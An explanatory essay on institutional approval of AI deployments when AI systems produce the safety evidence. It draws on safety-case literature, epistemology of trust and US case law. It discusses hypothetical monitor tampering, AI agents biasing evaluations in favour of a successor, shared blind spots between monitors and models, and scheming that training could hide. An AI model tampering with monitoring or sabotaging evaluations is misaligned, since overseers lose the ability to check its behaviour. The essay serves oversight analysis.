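# Institutional Approval That Rests on AI-Produced Evidence

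## How approval works and where AI-produced evidence enters it

Institutions control dangerous activities largely by requiring permission for them. An aircraft type needs a certificate before airlines can carry passengers in it. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, a new model needs approval from senior staff. The people who give permission seldom do the underlying work themselves. They read what others have prepared, ask questions, and approve or refuse. AI systems now prepare a growing part of what approvers read.

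In a hypothetical case, an AI company has trained a new model and wants to deploy it internally to write code, run experiments and operate company systems alongside the staff. A committee of five must decide whether to approve the deployment. The committee has a 40-page risk report, which AI systems drafted from tests that AI systems ran. The report ends with a recommendation to go ahead under certain safeguards. According to page 23, the model tried to tamper with its own monitoring in 3 of 4,000 test runs. No member of the committee wrote any of the tests, and none has read more than a handful of the 4,000 records.

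### The terms

If the five say yes, they give an authorisation, or approval, which is a decision to let a consequential action go ahead, made by someone entitled to decide. The approver is whoever gives or refuses approval, here the committee as a whole. The 40 pages are AI-produced evidence, meaning test results, analyses, summaries or explanations that come mainly from AI systems. The count of 3 in 4,000 came from a monitor, an AI system that reads the activity of other AI systems and flags whatever looks harmful or wrong.

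A report of this kind usually aims to be a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case has four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies which model the case covers, who will have access and what safeguards will run. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's sketch, the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives. The evidence supports those arguments and includes an account of how the developer obtained it. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

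Nuclear power and aviation use safety cases too. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that following a rulebook of design standards did not push developers to assess safety as a whole. Critics of safety cases say that an adequate one is very hard to write and review, and that a poor one produces false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do, so a lot depends on the people who review them.

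Suppose one member of the committee doubts the figure on page 23. She has three options, which take very different amounts of work. She can reconstruct the result by building the test afresh, running the model through it, deciding for herself what counts as tampering, and seeing whether she gets a rate near 3 in 4,000. She can check it, for example by reading fifty of the records that the monitor passed as clean. Or she can trust it because the team and the systems behind it have a good track record. These options fail in different ways. If the test was badly designed, reconstructing the result has a fair chance of exposing that, but reading fifty records probably won't, because she would be assuming that the design is sound. If she trusts the figure, she relies on what she knows about the source in general and learns nothing further about this particular number.

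When she trusts, she relies for a belief on someone or something whose grounds she cannot fully assess. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence. There is nothing shameful in it, and anyone who takes a prescribed pill is in the same position. But it matters a good deal whether the chain of people relying on other people ends with someone who has done the work.

### Five steps from test to signature

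Buhl and colleagues describe three stages on the way to a go/no-go decision. The developer produces the safety case, an internal or external party reviews it, and the decision-makers receive it and decide. Sometimes one body, such as a regulator, both reviews and decides. Where AI systems do much of the work, it helps to cut the process more finely, because condensing the evidence and proposing a course of action become separate jobs that a machine can take over separately. In the committee's case the chain runs like this:

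1. Producing evidence. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) write the test environments, put the new model through 4,000 runs and store the records.
2. Reviewing it. A monitor reads the records and flags suspicious ones, another AI system goes over the flags, and staff look at a few of what remains.
3. Summarising it. An AI system turns the records and flags into 40 pages, mostly by leaving things out.
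4. Recommending. The draft closes with a proposal to deploy under named safeguards.
5. Authorising. Five people vote.

Each step uses the output of the previous one. The committee can ask to see more, but its idea of what to ask for comes from the 40 pages.

### How far AI has taken over each step

The most systematic public account is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), from Apollo Research, which tests frontier models and has probed Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors for weaknesses. It divides the delegation of AI research to AI agents into three components: work execution, review and decision-making. Work execution covers tasks such as writing research code or filtering training data. Review covers both watching agents for harmful behaviour and judging the quality of their plans and results. Decision-making covers direction-setting, which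 means choosing research questions and experiments, and authorisation, which means approving go/no-go decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong. Pistillo and colleagues read the public evidence as showing that companies have handed over nearly all of the execution, are quickly handing over the review, and have handed over much less of the decision-making.

Producing evidence is part of execution, and AI's reported share of execution is large. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the share had passed 80% by May 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues put it above 90% as of November 2026.

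For research work other than code, Anthropic measures AI involvement on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher. Anthropic found no measured area at AL5.

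The committee cares about safety testing, but none of these figures isolates it, and the evidence on it is qualitative. Anthropic has told investors that Claude takes part in automated evaluations and audits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that it uses agents that execute code in "training, evaluating, and securing future models". Pistillo and colleagues add that AI agents generate the environments in which companies test their models.

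Reviewing has also shifted towards AI. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it merges, and monitors read the agents' activity, of which people see only a tiny fraction. The case for automated review is reasonable. Anthropic ran its reviewer over old changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which very good engineers had missed. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents also already filter, analyse and summarise evaluation findings.

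The evidence on recommending is indirect. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course in a working session, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. In 64% of cases, the best model of April 2026 proposed a better step than the human had taken, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The result is weak evidence about who gives better advice overall, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly and used another Claude model as the judge. But it suggests why staff might start to ask for such advice.

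At the authorising stage, identifiable people still make the large go/no-go decisions: chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and, at some companies, a Responsible Scaling Officer, who answers for the company's safety policy. The 26% figure doesn't support the inference, which Pistillo and colleagues draw in their summary, that companies are increasingly handing over deployment decisions as well. At the "leads" level a person still approves the output, and the body of their paper describes people as still making the go/no-go decisions.

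For smaller authorisations, such as routine code changes, software already decides whether a human needs to approve. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of a post that Anthropic published in October 2026, describes how the team behind the coding tool Claude Code approves changes to its own software. A classifier sorts each change by risk. High-risk changes need two human approvals and ordinary product changes need one. Low-risk changes, such as documentation or features that only employees see, need none if the automated reviews find nothing. Another classifier can call in a person even when the risk tier doesn't require one.

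The team's reason is that nobody can read every change line by line now that the number of changes per day across Anthropic's shared codebase has risen from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The team can also point to a drop of more than 40% between June and September in the share of changes it later had to undo. But the scheme relies on engineers being able to switch off a faulty feature or restore the previous version. A company can also withdraw a model, but by then the model may have been acting inside the company's systems for some weeks.

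All of these numbers come from the companies themselves. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic acknowledged that third parties have not independently verified several of its operating metrics, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution" of code. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so a high percentage helps advertise its product. It built the 26% index from internal work records such as Slack messages. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, date the start of the rise to 26% to March rather than February. Outsiders have had limited success in checking the figures. Pistillo and colleagues note that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment so far. The overall trend seems secure, but the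 exact percentages deserve less weight.

The companies, too, have not settled whether the last step will follow the others. Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors without human direction or authorisation between 2027 and 2028. But Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its amended filing, does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. The article adds that the company is considering a policy change to keep people in charge. Anthropic has not yet said which decisions it would reserve for them.

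### What may be new

Large institutions have always approved things that no single member could reconstruct. No director of an aircraft maker could redo both the stress calculations for the wing and the tests on the flight software, but for each task the company employed someone who could. A director with doubts could question that engineer in person about how she knew. The institution as a whole had the knowledge, though it was spread among its members.

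When AI produces the evidence, there may be nobody in the institution who understands it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the claim, from Anthropic's post on code review, that no one keeps a complete mental model of the Claude Code codebase. This is weak evidence on its own, because large programs have been too big for any one person to understand for decades. It matters more whether each part still has someone who understands it. A remark in the same post, as @IT summarises it, bears more directly on this. Code review used to both find defects and spread an understanding of the code through the team. Machines can take over the search for defects, and perhaps do it better, but then the understanding stops spreading. Chan and colleagues fear the same for AI research as a whole, where people who take less part in the work could lose both the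 occasions and the expertise to find its faults. Nobody outside the companies can tell how far this has gone for safety evidence in particular.

The producer of the evidence has also changed. A developer who writes its own safety case already wants approval, and independent review exists partly for that reason. In the committee's case, though, the agents that ran the tests may be close relatives or earlier copies of the model under test. This raises two separate worries. The first is that the agents may have a stake in the outcome. If training has given them an aim that their developers did not intend, they might bias the results in favour of a successor that shares it, and Pistillo and colleagues take this kind of sabotage seriously as a risk. The second is that the agents may share the model's faults, which requires no motive. Suppose the company trained the monitor and the new model on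 similar data, and neither treats a certain way of editing log files as tampering. The monitor could then work as intended and still report 3 cases in 4,000 when the true number is 60. Adding another reviewer from the same family would help little. Chan and colleagues count the reliable use of AI systems to oversee AI systems among the unsolved problems.

Suppose the five committee members vote yes. Nobody disputes their right to do so, but as Pistillo and colleagues put it, "Formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision", and it is hard to say what would. One workable test is to ask what the committee would have done had the model been unsafe. Perhaps something in the report, or something the members could find out with the help available to them, would probably have led them to refuse. Or perhaps they would have received much the same 40 pages and signed those too, in which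 case the decision was made earlier in the process, possibly at a step where no person was present.

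## When it is reasonable to approve on someone else's knowledge

The five committee members cannot redo the 4,000 test runs, and almost everything they know about the new model comes from the report. Their vote can still be reasonable. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about when a person may rely on knowledge she cannot check, and most think she often may. But they had human experts in mind, and some of their reasons for relying on people don't apply to software.

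### Relying on human experts

John Hardwig opened the modern discussion with papers in 1985 and 1991. When a research team divides its work, no member holds the full justification for the joint result. Hardwig concluded that either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it despite having trust in colleagues in place of much of the evidence. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls the position that grew out of this the "necessary trust view". Scientists have to trust one another's honesty and care because they can't double-check everything and often lack the training to try. This trust is moral, in that a colleague who invents data betrays the team, whereas a faulty thermometer only disappoints it. The trust also comes with controls, such as peer review and records detailed enough for another expert to retrace the work.

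On this view, a director may approve a wing she could not have designed. She would decide worse if she relied only on what she could work out herself. She still needs grounds for believing one expert over another. Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* considers a novice facing two experts who disagree and lists five sources of evidence the novice could use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

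Most of these ways of judging experts work badly on the AI systems behind the committee's report. Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow an argument can still notice which expert handles objections well. But language models produce fluent answers easily, so fluency is poor evidence of their competence. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. Agreement doesn't help much either. Goldman pointed out that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would have agreed with whatever the first one said, and a monitor built from the same model family as the agents it watches is close to that case.

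Third-party appraisals exist, but they tend not to test understanding. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, an audit under that standard establishes that management processes exist but does not address whether staff understand their work. The company's interest in deploying is well known, but the committee cannot learn from a disclosure form whether training has left the model with aims of its own.

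The remaining source is track records, which Goldman considers the most promising. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but she can see whether the sky goes dark. AI systems have an advantage over human experts here because a company can run them on thousands of cases with known answers. But the committee can rarely observe whether the claims it cares about most are true. If a report calls sabotage very unlikely and nobody notices any for six months, the claim may have been true, or sabotage may have gone undetected. A track record also covers only the kind of task that produced it. Konrad and colleagues describe a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond its abilities.

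The philosopher of law Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person should normally follow an authority if doing so will help her act better, by the reasons that already apply to her, than working things out herself. The authority's ruling then replaces her own weighing of those reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the "track-record" argument for this, which both Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski have made. Suppose a monitor classifies 95% of records correctly and a committee member 80%. If she overrules the monitor whenever they disagree, her accuracy drops to 80%.

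This argument works for someone who only wants to be right about each record, but it fits a committee badly, because the company set up the committee to catch what the earlier steps had missed. Five people who adopt every recommendation will be wrong exactly as often as the recommendations are. Raz later added that following an authority serves a person only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for herself. Some people would say that humans ought to decide whether to release a powerful model even if this makes the decisions somewhat less accurate. That is a claim about who should govern, so no track record could settle it.

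### What changes when software did the work

Scientists have always used instruments that they didn't understand. The necessary trust view can explain this, since the user trusts someone who built the instrument, understands it and answers for it. Koskinen argues that many machine-learning systems have no such person behind them. The argument relies on Paul Humphreys's idea of "essential epistemic opacity". A process is essentially opaque to people if, given their nature, they cannot know everything relevant about how it reaches its result. Its developers therefore cannot fully understand it either. In one experiment, researchers printed a small, garish patch that made image classifiers report a toaster in almost any scene, and why it worked was not entirely clear. Koskinen looks for a theory that would reconcile reliance on such systems with the need for trust between responsible people,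 and finds none.

An AI agent wrote the test scripts in the committee's evidence, but they are ordinary code, and a competent engineer could read one and vouch for it. Nobody can retrace the computation by which the monitor passed a record as clean. For now, though, the larger part of the problem may be how much readable material there is. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts. A company can address a shortage of readers by hiring people or producing less, but neither would make the monitor less opaque.

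Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, object on different grounds. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat an assertion as a commitment to defend what one has said. They argue that a machine cannot assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible. Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell, but the parrot hasn't told her so. By this argument, the sentence on page 23 about 3 cases in 4,000 is not anyone's testimony, and is worthless as evidence, until a person vouches for it. If that person's only defence is that it came from a machine, she has offered an excuse rather than a justification.

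If the parrot squawks reliably, its squawk is good evidence of something red, whether or not anyone answers for the bird, so "worthless" seems too strong. Sparrow and Flenady come close to granting this. They accept that a person can vouch for a machine without explaining how it works; it may be enough that her peers respect her judgement and she has seen the machine prove reliable over time. Someone still has to be able to answer for the number, and an engineer named on page 23 only because the form required a name hasn't vouched for it. The company can also wrong an employee by making her answer for a number she had no means of assessing.

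### Reliability in place of trust

One reply to Koskinen is to give up on trust and ask only for reliability. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek took this position in 2018, calling it computational reliabilism. As Koskinen reports it, scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently produces reliable results. They can show this with checks that are open to inspection: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

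Koskinen agrees that this describes current practice well but objects that it leaves out responsibility. That gap looks easy for an approver to fill, because people can take responsibility for the checks. Knowing what the checks covered is harder. If the company validated its monitor on records in which people had already marked the tampering, nobody knows how well it detects kinds of tampering that people didn't think to mark.

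Lange offers a compromise, the "total evidence" view. An AI system's output should count as one reason among the user's others, possibly a very weighty one, and should not replace them. In practice this gives a default with exceptions. The user defers unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
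- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider

This is close to how a sensible committee would behave anyway. A member who remembers that the previous model edited log files oddly has a reason of the last sort, which Raz's rule would have required her to set aside. But she can use an exception only if she knows it applies. If the monitor has a history of errors, she'll probably learn about it from the same 40 pages or not at all. Lange says that users must have the means to detect such conditions, and expects few current systems to meet the requirements easily.

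### Three answers to the committee's problem

Writers on AI governance have drawn very different conclusions from this. Bodkin and colleagues put theirs most bluntly, writing that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless," but their demand is milder. They want independent auditors to question the team responsible for a piece of work, and some responsible human to understand each key aspect of it. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the process and how the implementation behaves, and must know the findings well, but it needs to know only as much about the model's internals as the rest of the industry does. The auditors would not question the approvers themselves. Under this scheme, the chain would again end with a person who has the knowledge, as Hardwig's account requires, and the committee could then trust that person.

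This is a good answer to errors in the question being asked, because someone who doesn't know what a test was for can't notice that it measures the wrong thing. Bodkin and colleagues also offer some evidence that understanding is declining. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line, which suggests that reviewers are paying less attention but doesn't show that worse code was accepted.

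As a general principle, though, the answer is too strict, because it would make a patient's consent to an operation meaningless unless she understood the surgery. Understanding isn't sufficient either, because a team might explain every choice in its test and still overlook what the monitor overlooks about log files. The rule on internals has to be lenient, since otherwise nobody would pass, but it therefore leaves out the causes of the model's behaviour, which may matter most to a safety committee.

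Konrad and colleagues start from surgeons. Societies license them without a theory of what goes on in a surgeon's brain, relying on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw the licence. The paper proposes the same for AI. An institution should authorise a particular use, never a model in general, and only if six properties are in place. The use stays within a declared domain, there is an independent way to check the outputs, somebody monitors performance after release, a named actor is accountable, affected people can contest outcomes, and there are triggers, fixed in advance, for withdrawing the system. For a deployment *d*, each property scores 0 or 1, and the lowest score decides:

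$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d)=\min_i v_i(d)$$

A single missing property therefore blocks authorisation, however good the rest are. Medicine does well on most of the list but would often fail. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 62 (9.0%) had a prospective study for surveillance after release.

The two papers conflict less than their slogans do. Konrad and colleagues reject the demand that someone explain a model's internals before deployment, but Bodkin and colleagues don't make that demand, so a company could adopt both schemes.

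The licensing approach works best where mistakes are visible and can be undone, as with a wrongly refused loan. The committee's model would work across a broad domain, writing code, running experiments and operating company systems, and it could do lasting damage before any trigger fired. The scoring also records only whether a property is present and sufficiently documented, so a well-documented withdrawal procedure might score 1 even if nobody would dare to use it.

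Deception is harder still for this approach. Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives. They reply that understanding a model doesn't bring control over it, and cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazard information inside a model and getting correct output from it. That is a fair reply to an engineer who hopes to repair the model, but the committee doesn't have to repair it. The members could refuse approval if inspection revealed a deceptive objective.

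The remaining answer is to let AI systems take over decisions once they have earned trust. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, lists deference to credible AI advisers as one of four kinds of argument that a developer might use to justify a powerful system. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a February 2025 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, extends the idea to handing over safety research. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked how people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones could train an AI that can. If they keep choosing the most reassuring argument, training on their choices produces an AI that gives reassuring arguments, which may not be good ones.

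Clymer, who wrote the post, answered with a chain of small steps. People first build an AI that faithfully reproduces what a top expert would do in three months of work. Copies of it build and check a six-month version, which builds a twelve-month version, and so on up to decades. Clymer argues that the people who started the chain could trust the final systems, even though they could not control them, because each system had only a small change to vet.

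Other commenters doubted nearly every step. They objected that if an early system shows signs of scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), training against those signs may only make it better at hiding them. They also objected that many short efforts don't generally add up to one long one. Clymer conceded that the proposal was probably far from the best available, and that preventing this kind of faking is the main problem humans have to solve.

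Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a later post, is more guarded. It says deference requires systems that aren't scheming and that are also wise and competent at work nobody can check. The post mostly assumes that scheming has been dealt with separately. The hope is that a good enough first generation would make each successor more trustworthy, but the post says it is unclear how this would work or how easy it would be to get there. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead, it puts the chance of success above 90%, a personal estimate not based on measurement. It also says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" but is probably the best strategy left if time runs out.

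If AI advisers became much better judges than the five members, keeping the human vote could make decisions worse. This is a sound point in the case for deference, and one that tends to be missing from the other two answers. A company could also defer on some tasks and not on others. But somebody has to approve the handover, and the evidence would consist largely of tests that AI systems had run on tasks that people could check, used to justify trust on tasks that people can't check. The committee's problem would therefore remain, with many approvals replaced by a single one that would be very hard to reverse if it were mistaken.

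### A working test

What must the committee's own vote be like? Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, comes closest to saying. Hill's account of authorisation asks for an identifiable authority, reasons open to inspection, effective intervention, and a forum entitled to demand an account. It does not ask executives to reconstruct every operation of a model, which Hill thinks would be neither feasible nor necessarily informative. The account is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether it improves decisions. With one addition it gives a usable test. An approval is a real decision to the extent that it has:

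1. Identifiable authority. Particular people are entitled to decide, and the action does not go ahead by default if they do nothing.
2. Inspectable reasons. The approvers can get at the main premises, the known limitations and the open doubts, and can question them.
3. Power to refuse or alter. They can say no, or say yes to something narrower, and the answer holds.
4. Answerability. Someone else can require them to explain the decision, and the record contains the grounds they accepted as well as their signatures.
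5. Discriminating power. They are appreciably likelier to approve a sound proposal than an unsound one.

The fifth condition is an addition to Hill's. Hill makes the related request that approvers match their reliance on a source to the evidence of its competence, but a committee could meet the first four conditions and still fail the fifth. Its members might have full authority, read the whole report, feel free to refuse and expect hard questions from the board, yet receive much the same 40 pages whether or not the model was safe.

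Suppose 900 of every 1,000 proposals are sound, and two committees each approve 98% of the sound ones. Committee A also approves 90% of the unsound ones, while committee B approves only 30% of them.

| | Committee A | Committee B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved (of 900) | 882 | 882 |
| Unsound proposals approved (of 100) | 90 | 30 |
| All approvals | 972 | 912 |
| Share of approvals that are sound | 90.7% | 96.7% |

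Before either committee meets, an outsider should be 90% confident that a given proposal is sound. Approval by committee A raises this to about 91%, so she learns almost nothing from it. Approval by committee B raises it to about 97%. In general, approval multiplies the odds of soundness by the ratio of the committee's approval rate for sound proposals to its approval rate for unsound ones, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For committee A the ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, which moves the odds from 9 to 1 to 9.8 to 1. For committee B it is 0.98/0.30, or about 3.3, which moves them to roughly 29 to 1.

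Nine in ten of committee A's approvals turn out well, but nearly all the credit belongs to the people and systems that prepare the proposals. If their work deteriorated until only half the proposals were sound, 52% of committee A's approvals would be sound, against 77% of committee B's. Refusing some proposals doesn't prove judgement either, because a committee that turned down one in ten proposals at random would also have a ratio of 1. To estimate the ratio, the company needs to know how often the committee approves unsound proposals. Ordinary records won't show this, because an unsound proposal that gets approved looks like a sound one until something breaks. The company could estimate the rate by submitting proposals with planted flaws.

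The fifth condition requires the outcome to depend, to some useful degree, on whether the proposal is sound. The committee can meet it and still be wrong on a particular occasion, just as a judge who gets a case wrong has still decided it. An official who tosses a coin has also decided in the legal sense, but a safety committee that worked this way would not serve its purpose.

Understanding matters to this condition mainly because it usually helps people tell sound work from unsound. A machine-checked proof can also do this with less understanding, even if no member could have found the proof. The committee can rely on AI reviewers for help too, up to a point. Suppose an AI reviewer removes 70 of the 100 unsound proposals before the meeting and the committee approves everything that is left. The company as a whole is then well protected, but the committee has contributed nothing, and the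 AI reviewer has in effect made the decision. If the committee can't do better than that with the evidence it has, Hill advises approving something smaller or easier to reverse, which may be more defensible than asking for a longer report.

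## What the law asks of those who decide on evidence prepared by others

Courts faced a version of the committee's problem long before AI. Ministers sign orders that their staff have written, and company boards approve mergers on a chief executive's word. When someone harmed by such a decision sues, a judge may have to work out whether the person who signed actually made the decision. Most of the resulting rules would not bind the five members, because they protect specific groups (livestock dealers, shareholders, teachers, borrowers) from certain kinds of decision-maker. They are still worth applying to the committee's vote because opposing lawyers have argued over what each one means.

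### The duty to consider the evidence

In 1930 the US Department of Agriculture opened an inquiry into what market agencies at the Kansas City stockyards charged for their services. Three years later the Secretary of Agriculture ordered lower maximum rates. The agencies brought fifty suits, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court four times. They complained mainly that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument, and they alleged that the Secretary knew only what his staff had told him.

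In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a statute that required a "full hearing" before the Secretary of Agriculture could set rates. It held that a rate order is invalid if an assistant considered the evidence and arguments and the Secretary did not. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", but he did not require the officer to hear the evidence in person. An examiner may take the evidence, and competent subordinates may sift and analyse it, but the officer who decides must then consider and appraise the evidence that justifies the result. The Court left open whether the Secretary could delegate the whole job to an assistant. If he could, the assistant would have to make the order as well as hold the hearing.

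The case went back to the trial court, where the Secretary testified that he had read parts of the record to get the gist, read the briefs and the transcript of the argument, and talked to his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court declared the order void because the officials who had argued the government's side had also drafted the findings, and the agencies had no chance to answer those findings before the Secretary adopted them. The Court did not base its decision on how much he had read.

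He issued a new order in 1939. The trial court let the agencies question him at length about how he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits. They pressed him about a memorandum he had disregarded, in which one of his own officials had raised points in their favour. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order and added that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". Justice Frankfurter reasoned that nobody may question a judge in this way, and that the administrative process deserves the same respect. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed exceptions, chiefly for a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

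American officials therefore have a duty to consider the evidence, and the people affected have very little means of finding out whether they did.

Five members who read the 40 pages and asked sensible questions would probably satisfy the 1936 ruling, if AI systems can count as "competent subordinates", a question nobody had reason to ask then. The 1938 ruling is harder for them to satisfy, because AI systems both ran the tests and drafted the findings, and nobody had the job of responding to the draft. The company could fix this with fairly little effort by giving someone the draft a week early and asking for the best case against deployment.

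The 1941 ruling is a poor model for a company. Frankfurter was protecting one branch of government from another. A company that wants to know whether its own committee works has no such concern, so it can ask each member what she read and what nearly changed her mind.

### Directors who rely on experts

Company law is closer to the committee's situation, and Delaware's applies to some of the companies concerned, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated there. The best-known Delaware case on uninformed approval is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railway car leasing company Trans Union, negotiated its sale to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share when the shares traded at about $38. The board approved the sale on 20 September 1980 in a meeting of about two hours. The directors heard Van Gorkom speak for twenty minutes, but they had no valuation study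 or written summary of the terms, and they did not ask how he had arrived at $55. He had proposed the figure himself after working out what a buyer could finance. He signed the agreement that evening, although neither he nor any other director had read it.

The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent in informing themselves before making the decision. It did not find that $55 a share was too low, and left the lower court to determine the shares' fair value. The directors were experienced, and the court did not find that they had acted in bad faith. The case settled for $23.5 million.

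The directors based their defence partly on section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which protects directors who rely on reports. The court replied that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's talk did not qualify because he did not know the contents of the agreement he was presenting.

The legislature responded in 1986 by letting companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and a great many have done so. The case is now mainly a standard of conduct, since directors are less likely to have to pay damages themselves.

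Section 141(e) now fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reports from "any other person" if the director reasonably believes that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over the Walt Disney Company's payments to a departing president, the same court listed ways for a shareholder to defeat this defence. The shareholder can show, for example, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, that the company chose the expert carelessly, or that the board missed something so obvious that the expert's advice is no excuse. This is close to Lange's rule for relying on AI, in which the user defers by default and stops when certain warning signs appear.

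An AI system probably does not count as an expert under the statute. Delaware's general definition of "person" covers individuals and organisations such as companies and partnerships, and software is neither. A board might still claim protection for relying on AI-produced evidence in two ways, but it seems unsettled how far Delaware courts would accept either.

One option is for a human officer to present the analysis as her own report. The directors would then be relying on her, and a court could ask whether they had good reason to think the matter was within her competence. If she can't explain how the monitor arrived at 3 cases in 4,000, she is not in a much better position than Van Gorkom, who hadn't read his agreement. The other option is to treat the output as a record of the corporation, since the statute doesn't require expertise for records. A court might well resist that reading,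 because any company could then avoid the conditions on experts by having software save its output to a file.

If Delaware extended the protection to AI systems, its two conditions would carry over reasonably well. The company would need evidence that the system is competent at this task, and a record of why it chose this system over others. Cross-examination of the expert would be harder to replace, as would the licence and reputation that a human professional could lose.

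Section 141(e) covers directors and members of board committees, so by its terms it does not protect the five if they are senior employees without seats on the board. They would still compare well with Trans Union's directors, because they have 40 pages in front of them and presumably time to read them. They could learn from the case to find out where the important number came from before relying on it.

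Courts that judge directors by their process can mistake paperwork for care. After 1985, boards began routinely buying "fairness opinions", letters in which an investment bank states that a price is fair. Critics have long thought that these letters protect directors more than they help them decide. A thick file used to show at least that somebody had spent time on the question. AI systems can produce one in minutes, so courts will be able to infer less about directors' care from paperwork than they once could.

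### Scores that nobody could check

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly on a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had improved her pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a method it kept secret. The district used low scores as a ground for ending teachers' contracts but did not verify the calculations. The teachers' expert, who had limited access, could not reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's score could also change other teachers' scores, and the district would not rerun the whole analysis to fix a single mistake.

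In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers could take their due-process claim to trial. He reasoned that SAS, the company that calculated the teachers' scores, was entitled to its trade secrets, but if that secrecy left teachers with no way to challenge a score, the remedy was to stop the district from dismissing them based on it. He compared the case to *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed the samples. Smith rejected the teachers' broader claim that the scores were too irrational to use at all. The two sides settled later that year, with the district agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not verify. The ruling has limited weight as precedent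 because it came from a single trial-level judge and the due-process claim never went to trial.

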